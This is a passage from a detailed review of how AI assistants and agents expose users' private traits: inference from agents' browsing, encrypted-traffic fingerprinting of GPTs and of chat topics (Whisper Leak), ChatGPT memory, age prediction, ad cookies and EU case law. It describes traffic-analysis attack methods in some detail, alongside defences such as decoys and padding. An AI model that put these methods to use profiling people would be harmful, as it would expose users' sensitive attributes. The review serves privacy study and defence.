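To test whether user attributes could be inferred, the researchers used fictional Americans from an existing collection, each described by 32 traits. To simulate a week of use, GPT-4o wrote seven sessions of three to five queries for each persona. An agent carried out the queries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed the traits from the domains the agent had visited. Gemini's prompt included three examples, each listing a persona's domains and traits. Thirty-five personas remained for the test.

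The similarity scores again ran from 0 to 1:

| Kind of trait | Examples | Three sessions | Seven sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational | Employment status, industry | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Psychographic | Political views, personality | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Behavioural | Lifestyle, mannerisms | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Demographic | Sex, religion, income | 0.39 | 0.45 |

With three sessions, the model scored above 0.7 on 6 to 10 traits for most personas. With seven sessions, this rose to 12 to 14 traits for most personas, with a maximum of 19. Longer observation helped with every kind of trait, as it had with browsing histories.

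However, a score above 0.7 does not always mean a good guess. An income guess that is off by $60,000 scores 0.7, as does an age guess that is off by nine years. If the personas' ages were spread evenly across the allowed range of 18 to 70, answering "44" every time would score 0.57 on average. The five personality traits are rated on a five-point scale, so a guess of "average" is never more than two steps off and always scores at least 0.5.

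The scores for individual traits are too high to be consistent with the averages in the table. Thirteen of the 16 demographic traits scored at least 0.66. Even if the other three had scored zero, the demographic average would be about 0.6 instead of 0.45. Jeong and colleagues do not explain the gap. One possible cause is that they counted traits the model left out as wrong in one calculation and ignored them in the other.

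### Veterans, health insurance and the majority guess

The model scored highest on health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90). Jeong and colleagues describe these scores as near-perfect, but they report no prior baseline for any trait. About 94% of American adults are not veterans, so if the personas resembled the population, answering "not a veteran" every time would have scored about 0.94, slightly higher than the model.

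About 92% of Americans have health insurance, so the model may have done slightly better on insurance than guessing that everyone was insured, but the difference is only about two of the 35 personas. The scoring may also have been generous, because it compared answers of several words by similarity in meaning, and "with health insurance coverage" is very similar to "without health insurance coverage". The worked examples could also have helped the model, since all three described non-veterans and the two that listed insurance described insured people. Neither score is good evidence that an agent's browsing reveals these facts.

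Sex is a better test, because the two answers are about equally common and the researchers gave no credit for a near miss. The model scored between 0.73 and 0.77, identifying the sex of roughly 26 of the 35 personas correctly, while blind guessing would get about half right. It scored in the same range on marital status, race and religion, but the baselines for those are higher, since most Americans are white and most are Christian.

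Some of the correct guesses repeated what the queries had already revealed. The researchers chose five traits at random for each persona and told GPT-4o to work them into the queries, openly or by implication. These traits mostly scored above 0.7, while the others generally scored lower but often above 0.5. On average, each trait was chosen for only five or six of the 35 personas, so these disclosures can't fully explain the result for sex. But GPT-4o also had the persona's description when it wrote the queries, so they may reflect a model's stereotypes, as in PrivacyTrace.

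### Decoy requests

Jeong and colleagues tested a defence in which the agent researches invented requests at the same time as the real one and shows the user only the real report. For instance, a question about recognising depression in a friend might run alongside one about whether yoga or meditation is better for sleep. The observer then sees the sites visited for both, mixed together.

| Decoys for each real request | Score for the user's goal | Same-task score |
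|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The first decoy provided most of the protection. Each decoy is a complete research task, so using five would mean about six times as much browsing as using none, with little more protection than one provides. Oddly, shuffling all the domains weakened the defence compared with keeping each request's sites in their original order. With one decoy, it raised the same-task score from 0.19 to 0.29.

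The test also favored the defender, because the observer was told to write down a single request. An observer who suspected a decoy could sort the sites by subject and write down two requests, one of which would be real. This would be harder with five decoys than with one, which may be a better reason to use several than the scores in the table.

To protect attributes, the decoys came from an invented person who differed from the user, for example in religion or politics. The median scores changed as follows:

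| Kind of trait | Without decoys | With decoys | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational | 0.90 | 0.68 | −24% |
| Demographic | 0.44 | 0.41 | −8% |
| Psychographic | 0.53 | 0.50 | −4% |
| Behavioural | 0.46 | 0.46 | None |

The decoys did not protect behavioural traits and barely protected psychographic ones, which include political views. Their effect on demographic and occupational traits is less clear. Elsewhere in the study, the median without decoys is 0.90 for demographic traits and 0.53 for occupational ones, so the labels may be wrong either there or in the decoy results.

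### Visiting fewer sites

An agent can also reveal less by visiting fewer sites. Jeong and colleagues found that most of the sites the agent visited added little to its reports. They reduced the share of domains it visited and had a model rate the usefulness of the reports from 1 to 10. The reports scored 8.55 with all the domains and 8.54 with a tenth of them, or about seven sites. The rating didn't fall much until the 2% level, where it was 7.65.

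When the agent visited a tenth as many domains, the observer's same-task score fell from 0.42 to 0.23. This protected nearly as well as one decoy, and it reduces traffic, whereas a decoy adds to it. The ratings came from a language model, though, which might overlook a missing source that an expert would want. Visiting fewer sites would also not help if one of the remaining domain names, such as a specialist clinic's, revealed the subject.

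### Recognising which agent someone uses

When the agent runs in a data centre, the operator has no list of the sites the agent visits. Zhang and colleagues tested what the operator could still infer with AgentPrint, their method for recognising agents from the size and timing of packets. They used 50 popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs, such as drawing diagrams or finding scientific papers.

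OpenAI's servers run these agents' tools, but the tool use still affects the traffic to the user's browser. An agent that generates an image sends some text, pauses, then sends a large burst of data, while a text-only answer produces a fairly even flow. AgentPrint divides each conversation into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction. A neural network then learns which patterns belong to which agent.

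The average F1 was 0.82 when the observer could see only the traffic to ChatGPT, and 0.87 when it could also see other connections, such as those to links the user followed. A random guess among the 50 agents would be right 2% of the time. When the researchers added conversations with 166 agents that the observer was not looking for, the 0.87 average fell to 0.85.

Agents would probably be harder to recognise in ordinary use than in Zhang and colleagues' test. They wrote their prompts to make each agent use its special functions, left out GPTs that had none, and discarded short text-only conversations. Their classifier most often confused agents that mainly produced plain text.

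Knowing which agent someone uses can reveal a sensitive attribute directly. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the names and descriptions of 12,432 GPTs and judge what their use would reveal about a person. The model judged that 3,184 pointed to a specific occupation, 159 to a religion, 110 to a health condition and 25 to a political orientation. No one checked these judgements against real users, but some are plausible, such as the inference that someone who uses a Quran assistant is Muslim.

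### From agents to occupations

Zhang and colleagues chose occupation for their main test of attribute inference. Their method needs no labelled users. It uses a US government database that breaks 923 occupations down into work activities, and a model identifies which activities each agent could help with. For example, an agent that helps with many activities typical of medical jobs, and few typical of others, counts as evidence of a medical job. AgentPrint adds up this evidence over a person's agents, giving more weight to those the person uses most.

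Most of the test users were simulated. For each occupation, one language model generated a description of a working day, and another picked the five agents, out of 55, that would be most useful on that day. The researchers then added random errors to these lists, at the rate they had found when identifying agents from traffic, instead of generating traffic for the simulated users.

The 49 real participants, whom Zhang and colleagues recruited online, selected which of the same 55 agents they would be likely to use at work and ranked their top five. They did not supply any traffic either, so this test used stated preferences, which may differ from what people actually do.

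| Users | Right group among three guesses | Always naming the three largest groups | First guess right | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated, in jobs where language models can help most | 73.9% | 52% | 41.2% | 21% |
| 5,538 simulated, in all occupations | 58.9% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 49 real participants | 69.1% | 67% | 46.3% | 27% |

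Of the 49 participants, 33 belonged to three of the 12 groups (managers, technologists, and clerks and service workers). An observer who knew this and named those three groups for everyone would have been right 67% of the time, almost as often as AgentPrint. All the top-3 results are far above the 25% expected from random guesses, but that figure assumes the groups were equally common.

AgentPrint's first guess at a person's job was right for 46.3% of the participants, compared with 27% for always answering "manager". This is evidence that the choice of agents reveals something about a person's job. The comparison is demanding because AgentPrint had no information about how common each group was. For medical workers, the first guess was right about 90% of the time, although there were only six of them.

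In PrivacyTrace, by contrast, the names and order of tools did not help a model beat blind guesses. The results most likely differ because the GPTs were specialised and participants could choose freely among them, much as people choose apps for their phones. Someone who gives every task to a single general-purpose agent would not leave a list of such choices.

### Traffic in the laboratory and outside it

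Other experiments have found clear patterns in agents' encrypted traffic. In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) had agents browse ten websites in 15 different styles, such as a bargain hunter or someone who skims recommended content. A classifier picked the right style about 84% of the time from the sizes and timing of 1,000 packets. Each style was one written profile that a language model acted out, so the result does not show that an observer could infer a real person's age or religion this way.

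*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including medical questions and contract analysis. A classifier recognised the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, but it had to choose only from those ten, and the researchers had already separated each task's traffic from everything else. A real operator would have to separate the traffic first, and would encounter many tasks that fit none of the ten. *ANT* (2026) compared 13 existing methods on the traffic of agents running on users' machines and found that the methods often confused activities with similar traffic.

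### Packet sizes and the topic of a chat

Packet sizes also leak information about ordinary chats. Assistants usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption barely changes the length of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could use these lengths to pick out chats on one topic. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and 11,716 unrelated questions, to 28 models.

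For 17 of the models, they estimated that an observer could find 5–20% of the chats about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one chat in 10,000 was on that topic. They caution that this is a projection, and the sample was too small to support it firmly. With fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, they could easily have missed a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an observer who caught 20% of the real cases would be right about only one in six flagged chats. The target questions were also very similar, so a broad topic such as health might be harder to recognise.

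Several companies changed their systems before the study appeared: OpenAI and xAI in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of an answer to disguise its size. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as served by Microsoft, this reduced the classifier's average precision only from 97.5% to 92.9%. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a Microsoft blog post about the same research, nevertheless describes the attack as no longer a practical risk on Microsoft's service.

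Random padding hides the length of individual words but would do little to hide the long pauses and large bursts when an agent uses a tool. To disguise those, a provider would have to delay data, which would make the agent slower, or send dummy packets, which would increase its traffic.

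## Profiles that platforms build: memory, age prediction and advertising

The platform running an assistant can read conversations whose contents a network operator would have to guess. Platforms use these conversations to profile people. ChatGPT keeps notes about its users to tailor its answers, OpenAI estimates whether users are adults, and both OpenAI and Meta use chats to select advertisements.

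### How ChatGPT writes its memories

OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version wrote "saved memories" only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. To save each memory, the model sent a sentence about the user to an internal tool named "bio", which stored it for later conversations.

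In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which reads past chats and writes memories without the user asking for them. A more capable version followed in 2026, first for paying users in the United States. It also revises old memories, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note about a past trip once July is over.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources for what ChatGPT remembers. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but the summary may leave things out. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a fact less often without deleting it from its source. To remove a saved memory completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any copies in files or connected apps.

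Remembered facts can also reach other companies, because ChatGPT may use them to word its web searches. OpenAI gives the example of dietary preferences in a restaurant search. If the Vienna traveller had told ChatGPT months ago that they eat halal food, the word "halal" could appear in a search today even if they had not typed it in today's request.

OpenAI is more cautious with medical customers. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected health information while using it. It tells ordinary users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory.

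### How many memories people asked for

Two studies of donated ChatGPT histories found that users had asked ChatGPT to save very few of the memories it stored about them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited regular users through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Zaman and Hoque used the histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan described earlier.

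| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 80, mostly in the US and Europe | 1,057 |
| Users with memories | 65 | 766 |
| Memories | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| How they detected a request | Trigger words such as "remember", "store" or "save" | Trigger words in four languages, including misspelt ones |
| Memories with no detected request | 96% | 95.36% |

Both teams looked for trigger words in the user message just before the memory. This method can mistake a message about saving money at a grocery store for a request to remember something, because it contains two of the words. It can also miss "from now on, call me Sam", which may be a request but contains none of them. The trigger words that Dash and colleagues list are all English, although 60% of their participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

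These errors are unlikely to change the conclusion. Even if Dash and colleagues had missed three requests for every one they found, 84% of the memories would still have been unrequested. Zaman and Hoque checked a sample of 200 messages to decide how close a misspelling had to be to count. A looser rule picked up questions such as "do you remember the news?"

Users may want some memories they didn't request, and OpenAI's documentation had said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. But another OpenAI page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", which was untrue of nearly all the memories in both studies. Users could also miss when ChatGPT saved something, because the "memory updated" notice did not always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried it themselves.

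Both studies cover only the older saved memories. Dreaming, the newer system, is designed to work without requests, so a similar count for it would presumably be even closer to 100%. That count would also be hard to make, because the data users can export no longer seems to include memory entries, according to Zaman and Hoque.

### Disclosures, inferences and a persistent cough

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the memories using definitions from European data protection law. It found personal data in 28% of them and the law's more sensitive categories, such as health or religion, in 7%. About 35% of participants had health information in at least one memory. The labels are rough, since they matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. Still, 7% is about 144 memories, and the researchers detected only 84 user requests to save anything. ChatGPT therefore probably saved some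 sensitive facts unasked, although OpenAI said it had trained the model not to.

The study also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. Nearly three-quarters of those memories recorded "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Others recorded more revealing information, such as loneliness or a fear of failure.

Most memories repeated something the user had disclosed. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories. Dash and colleagues describe this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users had written, but by their own definition the figure measures shared words, and common words such as "the" would raise it. In a more informative test, GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as having weak support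 and 4% as having none. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to.

About a fifth of memories therefore went at least slightly beyond the user's words. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the participant might have been choosing music for a friend.

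Memories also contain much less than the log they come from. GPT-4o found personal information in 61% of the queries that had not produced a memory (12,784 of 20,921). Dash and colleagues propose rewording queries before sending them, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting. Over 94% of such rewordings kept their models from attributing the sensitive fact to the user. An observer could still guess that someone who asks how to quit cannabis probably uses it.

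Zaman and Hoque used a language model to look for personal health information in 179,057 conversations and found it in 21.31% of them. About 65% of the conversations with health information contained only less sensitive kinds, mostly an age, sex or job given as context for a health question, or details of diet, exercise and sleep. About 7% of all conversations contained symptoms, stigmatised conditions, named clinics or doctors, or patient identifiers.

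Even that figure may include other people's illnesses, because this model too had to count a symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user said otherwise. Human reviewers agreed with the model in 94% of 200 cases, but they were checking whether it had followed the study's scoring guide, not whether the symptoms were the user's.

The results for memory are less consistent. The model assigned 41% of the memories to a health category but gave 82% of all memories the lowest risk score, which means no personal health data. If those scores are right, at most 18% of the memories contained such data.

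Zaman and Hoque's figures don't support their argument that memory disproportionately retains high-risk health information. High or extreme risk scores were equally common in conversations and memories, at about 3.6% of each. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but 4% of those in memories.

There is better evidence that memories can become outdated. In one memory, lightly altered to protect the user, ChatGPT recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The conversation was about a current illness, but the note describes a lasting condition and stays in the profile after the user recovers. Dreaming may not solve this, because a cough has no set end date, as a trip to Singapore does, and people rarely return to a chatbot to report that it has gone.

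### Assistants that read the browser

An assistant that runs as a browser extension can build a profile from the pages a person visits as well as from chats. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited the network traffic of the ten most popular such extensions and found that nine sent data to a company's servers to generate answers. Some did so automatically when the user searched the web.

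The researchers then tested for profiling. They revealed five facts about an invented user (location, age, gender, wealth and interests) through the user's online activity, then used prompts to check whether each assistant had picked them up and adapted its answers. In the search tests, the extensions ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider profiled the user on all five. These four also used the information after the user had moved on to something else. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling.

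This experiment shows that the extensions could form a profile and use it later, but it doesn't measure how often they would be right about real people. The traffic recordings are more worrying because they show that an extension called Merlin collected what users typed into web forms, including medical details on a university's health portal and a social security number on a US tax page. Merlin also sent users' queries to Google Analytics, a service that websites use to measure their traffic. An observer with this data would not need to infer anything from the pages' addresses, as the researchers in the browsing studies had to.

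### Estimating who is under 18

In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users are children. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics users discuss. OpenAI does not publish how much weight it gives each kind of evidence.

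The first three are metadata. Timing helped predict personality in the phone studies and could plausibly also help predict age, since school hours restrict when many teenagers can chat. A system that relied too heavily on timing might misjudge the age of a night-shift worker or a teacher on holiday.

If the system estimates that someone may be under 18, it moves their account to ChatGPT for Teens, even if they gave an adult's date of birth. This version reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and advice on extreme dieting, and it shows no advertisements. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version also avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. The estimate can change, so an adult may use the normal version for months before the system moves them.

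Adults can correct a mistake by proving their age to Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone verifies their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Verification isn't available to every account, but OpenAI says adults it has moved to the teen version can use it at any time.

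### Missed teenagers and misplaced adults

OpenAI acknowledges on its pages that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate there. The only figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to The Decoder's summary of its report, the system classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. The figure emerged during a dispute over a planned "adult mode" with erotic content, which OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed and the company postponed indefinitely. The system may have improved since.

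The share of adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers is unknown, but even a low error rate could affect many people because most users are adults. If 100 of 1,000 users were under 18, the system would identify 88 of them at the reported rate and miss 12. If it also misjudged 5% of the 900 adults, it would place 45 of them in the teen version, where they would make up about a third of that version's users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have been placed in the teen version and that they worried about the privacy of the correction process.

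OpenAI applies the teen protections when it lacks information or confidence about a user's age. This means it misses fewer children but places more adults in the teen version. The choice makes sense if exposing a child to harmful material is much worse than annoying an adult.

One argument for age prediction is that children can easily enter a false date of birth, so a platform that relies on stated ages will give many of them the adult version. OpenAI cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in impulse control, response to peers and perception of risk. The company also faces lawsuits over deaths, including a teenage boy's suicide, and a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into chatbots' effects on children. Requiring everyone to upload an ID would identify children more reliably, but it would mean collecting sensitive documents from hundreds of millions of adults, most of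 whom don't have to provide them when the platform predicts age instead.

However, OpenAI analyses the behaviour of everyone whose age is unverified, including people who gave their real age. Someone who objects can write to OpenAI or verify their age, so for many people the simplest way to stop OpenAI inferring their age is to disclose it, along with a picture of their face. Biometric Update, a trade publication, criticises OpenAI for describing this check as "fast" and "simple" without plainly calling it biometrics or facial recognition. Adults wrongly classified as minors must either verify their age or accept the restrictions.

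The benefit of age prediction depends on the protections it triggers. In October 2026, a watchdog group found that some guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended and called the product an "unacceptable risk" to children (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). If the group is right, some children whom the system identifies correctly still do not get the protection that justifies analysing everyone's behaviour.

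### Choosing advertisements from conversations

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said at the time that it would match advertisements to the topic of the current conversation, the person's past chats and their earlier interactions with advertisements. Users could switch off personalisation. OpenAI also said that advertisers would see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and not conversations. It said no advertisements would appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics.

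In December 2025, Meta started using conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to select advertisements and posts on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Its announcement gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. Meta excluded conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. The policy did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta says that data from Muse does not reach its advertising system.

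OpenAI's restriction, as announced, limits where an advertisement can appear, so it does not by itself prevent a past conversation about an illness from influencing an advertisement shown next to a recipe. Meta's restriction is broader because it bars using the sensitive topics as a basis for advertising.

Both restrictions depend on recognising a sensitive conversation. A request for halal restaurants might count as religion or as food. Excluding explicit conversations also leaves indirect evidence in place, like the popular Facebook pages that helped predict sexual orientation. An advertising system could learn which products gay men tend to click on and show those products to people with similar interests, without storing a label for sexual orientation.

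### A cookie on advertisers' sites

Advertising also gives OpenAI information about what people do outside ChatGPT. Companies that advertise in ChatGPT can install OpenAI code on their own websites, usually to find out whether people who saw an advertisement later bought something. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (2026), Buchodi, an independent security researcher, tested how this code works on a phone and compared the results with several months of traffic from 1,029 website addresses.

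The mechanism has three steps:

1. When someone uses ChatGPT's website, the software creates a random identifier, and OpenAI's server issues a signed token that ties it to the person's account.
2. The browser sends the token to OpenAI's advertising server, which stores the identifier in the browser as a cookie that lasts a year.
3. When the person later visits an advertiser's website, the browser requests OpenAI's code and sends the cookie along with the request.

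On Buchodi's phone, 12 commercial sites, including a pet shop, a furniture shop and an online course provider, caused the browser to send the same identifier to OpenAI. The mechanism also worked for people not logged in to ChatGPT. They received a device-linked identifier that lasted at least 27 days.

The code also collects the page's address, but removes the part after the question mark, where search terms often appear. The addresses Buchodi saw included pages about a medical condition and help with debt, and a form for people considering a lawsuit. OpenAI blocks some sensitive form fields, such as diagnoses and medical history, but a page's address can suggest the same information. The address is only a clue, because people read about illnesses they do not have, as Thelma Arnold did in the AOL search logs.

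Of the 881 advertisers whose setting for automatic matching was known, 638 also had it switched on, including every lender. The feature collects email addresses, phone numbers and names from the advertiser's page and hashes them before sending them, but OpenAI can still match the hashed email addresses against those of its own users. It sends postal codes and cities unhashed.

OpenAI's cookie policy lists the cookie under analytics, which it says helps it understand how its services perform and how people use them. OpenAI asks for consent to analytics and marketing separately, and every token Buchodi decoded showed consent to analytics. Someone who accepts analytics but refuses marketing would therefore still get a cookie that works on advertisers' sites. When Buchodi asked OpenAI about this on 14 September, its support team said it would pass the observations on internally but did not answer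 the question.

The title of Buchodi's article is overstated. OpenAI receives the account's identifier and the page address together, so it could link them. But as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) points out, nobody outside the company has seen it do so on its servers. There is also no evidence that the chatbot receives the browsing data or that OpenAI uses it to choose advertisements, and the company may use it only to count sales.

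The tracking also has gaps, since only about one ChatGPT session in five produced a token. Buchodi observed the mechanism in Chrome on Android but did not test desktop Chrome. The mechanism does not work in iPhone browsers, which block such cookies. OpenAI therefore sees much less of people's browsing than Google or Facebook, whose content appeared on most of the popular sites in Mozilla's study.

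### How often commercial profiles are wrong

Companies have sold profiles of internet users for years, and many of these profiles are inaccurate. For *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) bought access to more than 90 audiences from 19 data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal data. Each audience was supposed to consist of people who shared an attribute, such as an age range or an interest. The researchers ran three field tests to check whether the people in these audiences had that attribute.

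On average, using a broker's profile raised the chance of reaching someone with the wanted attribute by between 0% and 77%, compared with picking people at random. If 30% of internet users had the attribute, between 30% and 53% of the purchased audience would have it. Software that adjusts a campaign as it runs increased the gain to 123% on average. Neumann and colleagues concluded that, because the profiles cost extra, they were often not worth buying except for expensive advertising space.

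A later study suggests that accuracy depends mostly on who is being profiled. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and three others ran five field tests with 15 brokers. Brokers were more likely to have profiles of people with higher incomes, and those profiles were more likely to be correct. The researchers link this to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own. Differences between the brokers' methods explained almost none of the variation in accuracy.

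These results suggest that having a lot of data doesn't guarantee that a company's profiles are right. But they may underestimate how accurately an assistant's operator could profile its users. A data broker often has to join fragments from different sites and devices, any of which could belong to someone else in the household. People log in to accounts with OpenAI and Meta, and their conversations often contain facts that a broker would have to infer, as the donated ChatGPT histories did.

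An operator would still have trouble with people who share an account, ask questions for others or rarely use the assistant.

Advertisers can also profit from profiles that are usually wrong, as in the earlier example of a rare health condition, but that error rate would be unacceptable for deciding who is a child. Adults whom OpenAI mistakes for teenagers receive an email and can ask for a correction, but someone who sees an ad for debt relief often can't tell whether the platform inferred that they have debts, matched the ad to the topic of a chat or showed it to everyone.

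## The law on inferred attributes

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans most uses of sensitive data unless an exception applies. It covers data "revealing" someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. For an assistant's operator, the most useful exception is the user's explicit consent. Needing the data to fulfil a contract justifies much ordinary processing, but it is not enough to justify processing sensitive data.

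The EU's Court of Justice has ruled in three cases on data from which someone could only infer such attributes.

### A partner's name

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. The commission found that OT, the head of an environmental organisation, had not filed one. OT went to court, and the Lithuanian judges asked the Court of Justice whether publishing the declaration would count as processing sensitive data, even though the form did not ask about sexual orientation.

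On 1 August 2022, in *OT* (C-184/20), the Court held that it would, because anyone who compares the two names can deduce the person's sexual orientation. The Court acknowledged that the word "concerning" suggests a more direct link than "revealing". But reading "concerning" narrowly would have given health and sexual orientation less protection than religion or politics, and the Court saw no reason for that in the law's purpose.

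The deduction in *OT* was simple and usually correct. The court did not decide how the law treats weaker evidence, such as a single Facebook Like or film rating.

### Visits to sites and apps

In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from linking users' accounts to data about their activity elsewhere without their consent. Facebook collected much of this data through code on other companies' sites, as OpenAI can now do with its advertising cookie. During Facebook's appeal, a German court asked whether visits to gay dating sites, political parties' sites or health sites counted as sensitive data.

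In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided on 4 July 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that records of a user's visits to websites and apps are sensitive data if processing them allows a sensitive attribute to be revealed. It left the German court to check whether Meta's processing did. The rule applies whether or not the information is correct, whether or not the company was trying to obtain it, and whether it concerns the user or someone else. The Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

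A wrong guess can still break this law, even though researchers would count it as a failed inference. If a company had inferred that Thelma Arnold was ill from searches she made on behalf of her friends, it would have been wrong about her but would still have been processing health data.

### Orders from a pharmacy

The third case, *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued because the pharmacist had not obtained customers' explicit consent to process their names, addresses and orders. Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advised the Court, thought such orders were not health data. He reasoned that people buy these medicines for common complaints, for other people or just in case, so any conclusion about a customer's health would be speculative.

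The Court disagreed on 4 October 2024. It held that an order links a medicine and its uses to an identifiable customer, and that it is enough that the medicine is probably for that customer. If the medicine is for someone else, the delivery address or a message to the pharmacy might still identify that person. The Court did not say how probable the link has to be.

### A search for a dialysis clinic

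None of these cases involved an agent's tool calls, so what follows is an argument about how they would apply. Suppose the Vienna traveller's agent also sends a place search for a dialysis clinic near the hotel. Dialysis treats kidney failure, so the search suggests a specific illness more clearly than an order for a cold remedy does. The traveller may be asking on behalf of a relative, but *Meta Platforms* also covers information about other people. It would not help the map service that its only purpose was to return a list of addresses.

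A map service could reply that a search is weaker evidence than an order for medicine, because a search is free and an agent may make one unprompted. The service might also argue that it can't tell who the traveller is. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025, the Court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind the codes. This argument would be fairly good for a service that receives only "dialysis clinic, Vienna" from an address shared by thousands of users, but poor for one that requires a login. The assistant's operator could not use it, because the operator has the traveller's account.

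If the search is sensitive, the rule on mixed sets may require the operator to treat the rest of the task's log as sensitive too. The operator can ask the traveller for explicit consent. The map service normally has no contact with the traveller, so it would have to rely on the operator to obtain consent that covers both companies.

The original Vienna calls are harder to classify:

| Call | Why it might be sensitive | Why it might not be |
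|---|---|---|
| Search for "halal lunch" | The user or a companion is probably Muslim | Other people eat halal food too |
| Step-free route | A mobility problem is a common reason | A pram explains it just as well |
| Calendar with two busy slots | They fit prayer times, if the observer also has the restaurant search | On their own they say nothing about religion |
| Museum ticket for a small child | No clear reason | Article 9 does not cover being a parent |

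How much Article 9 covers depends on the missing threshold. In the earlier example of a rare condition, a classifier's flag raised the chance that a user had it from 2% to 16%. If any such increase made data sensitive, Article 9 would cover almost every log, since most records change the odds of some sensitive attribute. If the attribute had to be more likely than not, the flag would fall outside the ban, even though an advertiser could profit from it.

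### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A leaked draft would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive attribute, which would have reversed much of the three judgments. The Commission dropped that limit from the published proposal.

The published version instead adds an exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system or its training data despite efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove such data when it finds them or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using them in its outputs or disclosing them. This could help the operator of an assistant whose training data include chats about illness, but it would be much less useful to a map service that only stores searches.

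The proposal would write into the GDPR that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are not personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another company can. The Commission could also set criteria for deciding when such data stop being personal for a given recipient. The GDPR, including Article 9, might then not apply to a tool server that receives calls without names. The re-identification studies are a reason for caution about treating such calls as anonymous.

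The Commission can only propose such changes, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments decide on them. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly urged them not to adopt the new definition of personal data, arguing that it went well beyond a technical clarification and would weaken protection.

### Inferences under California law

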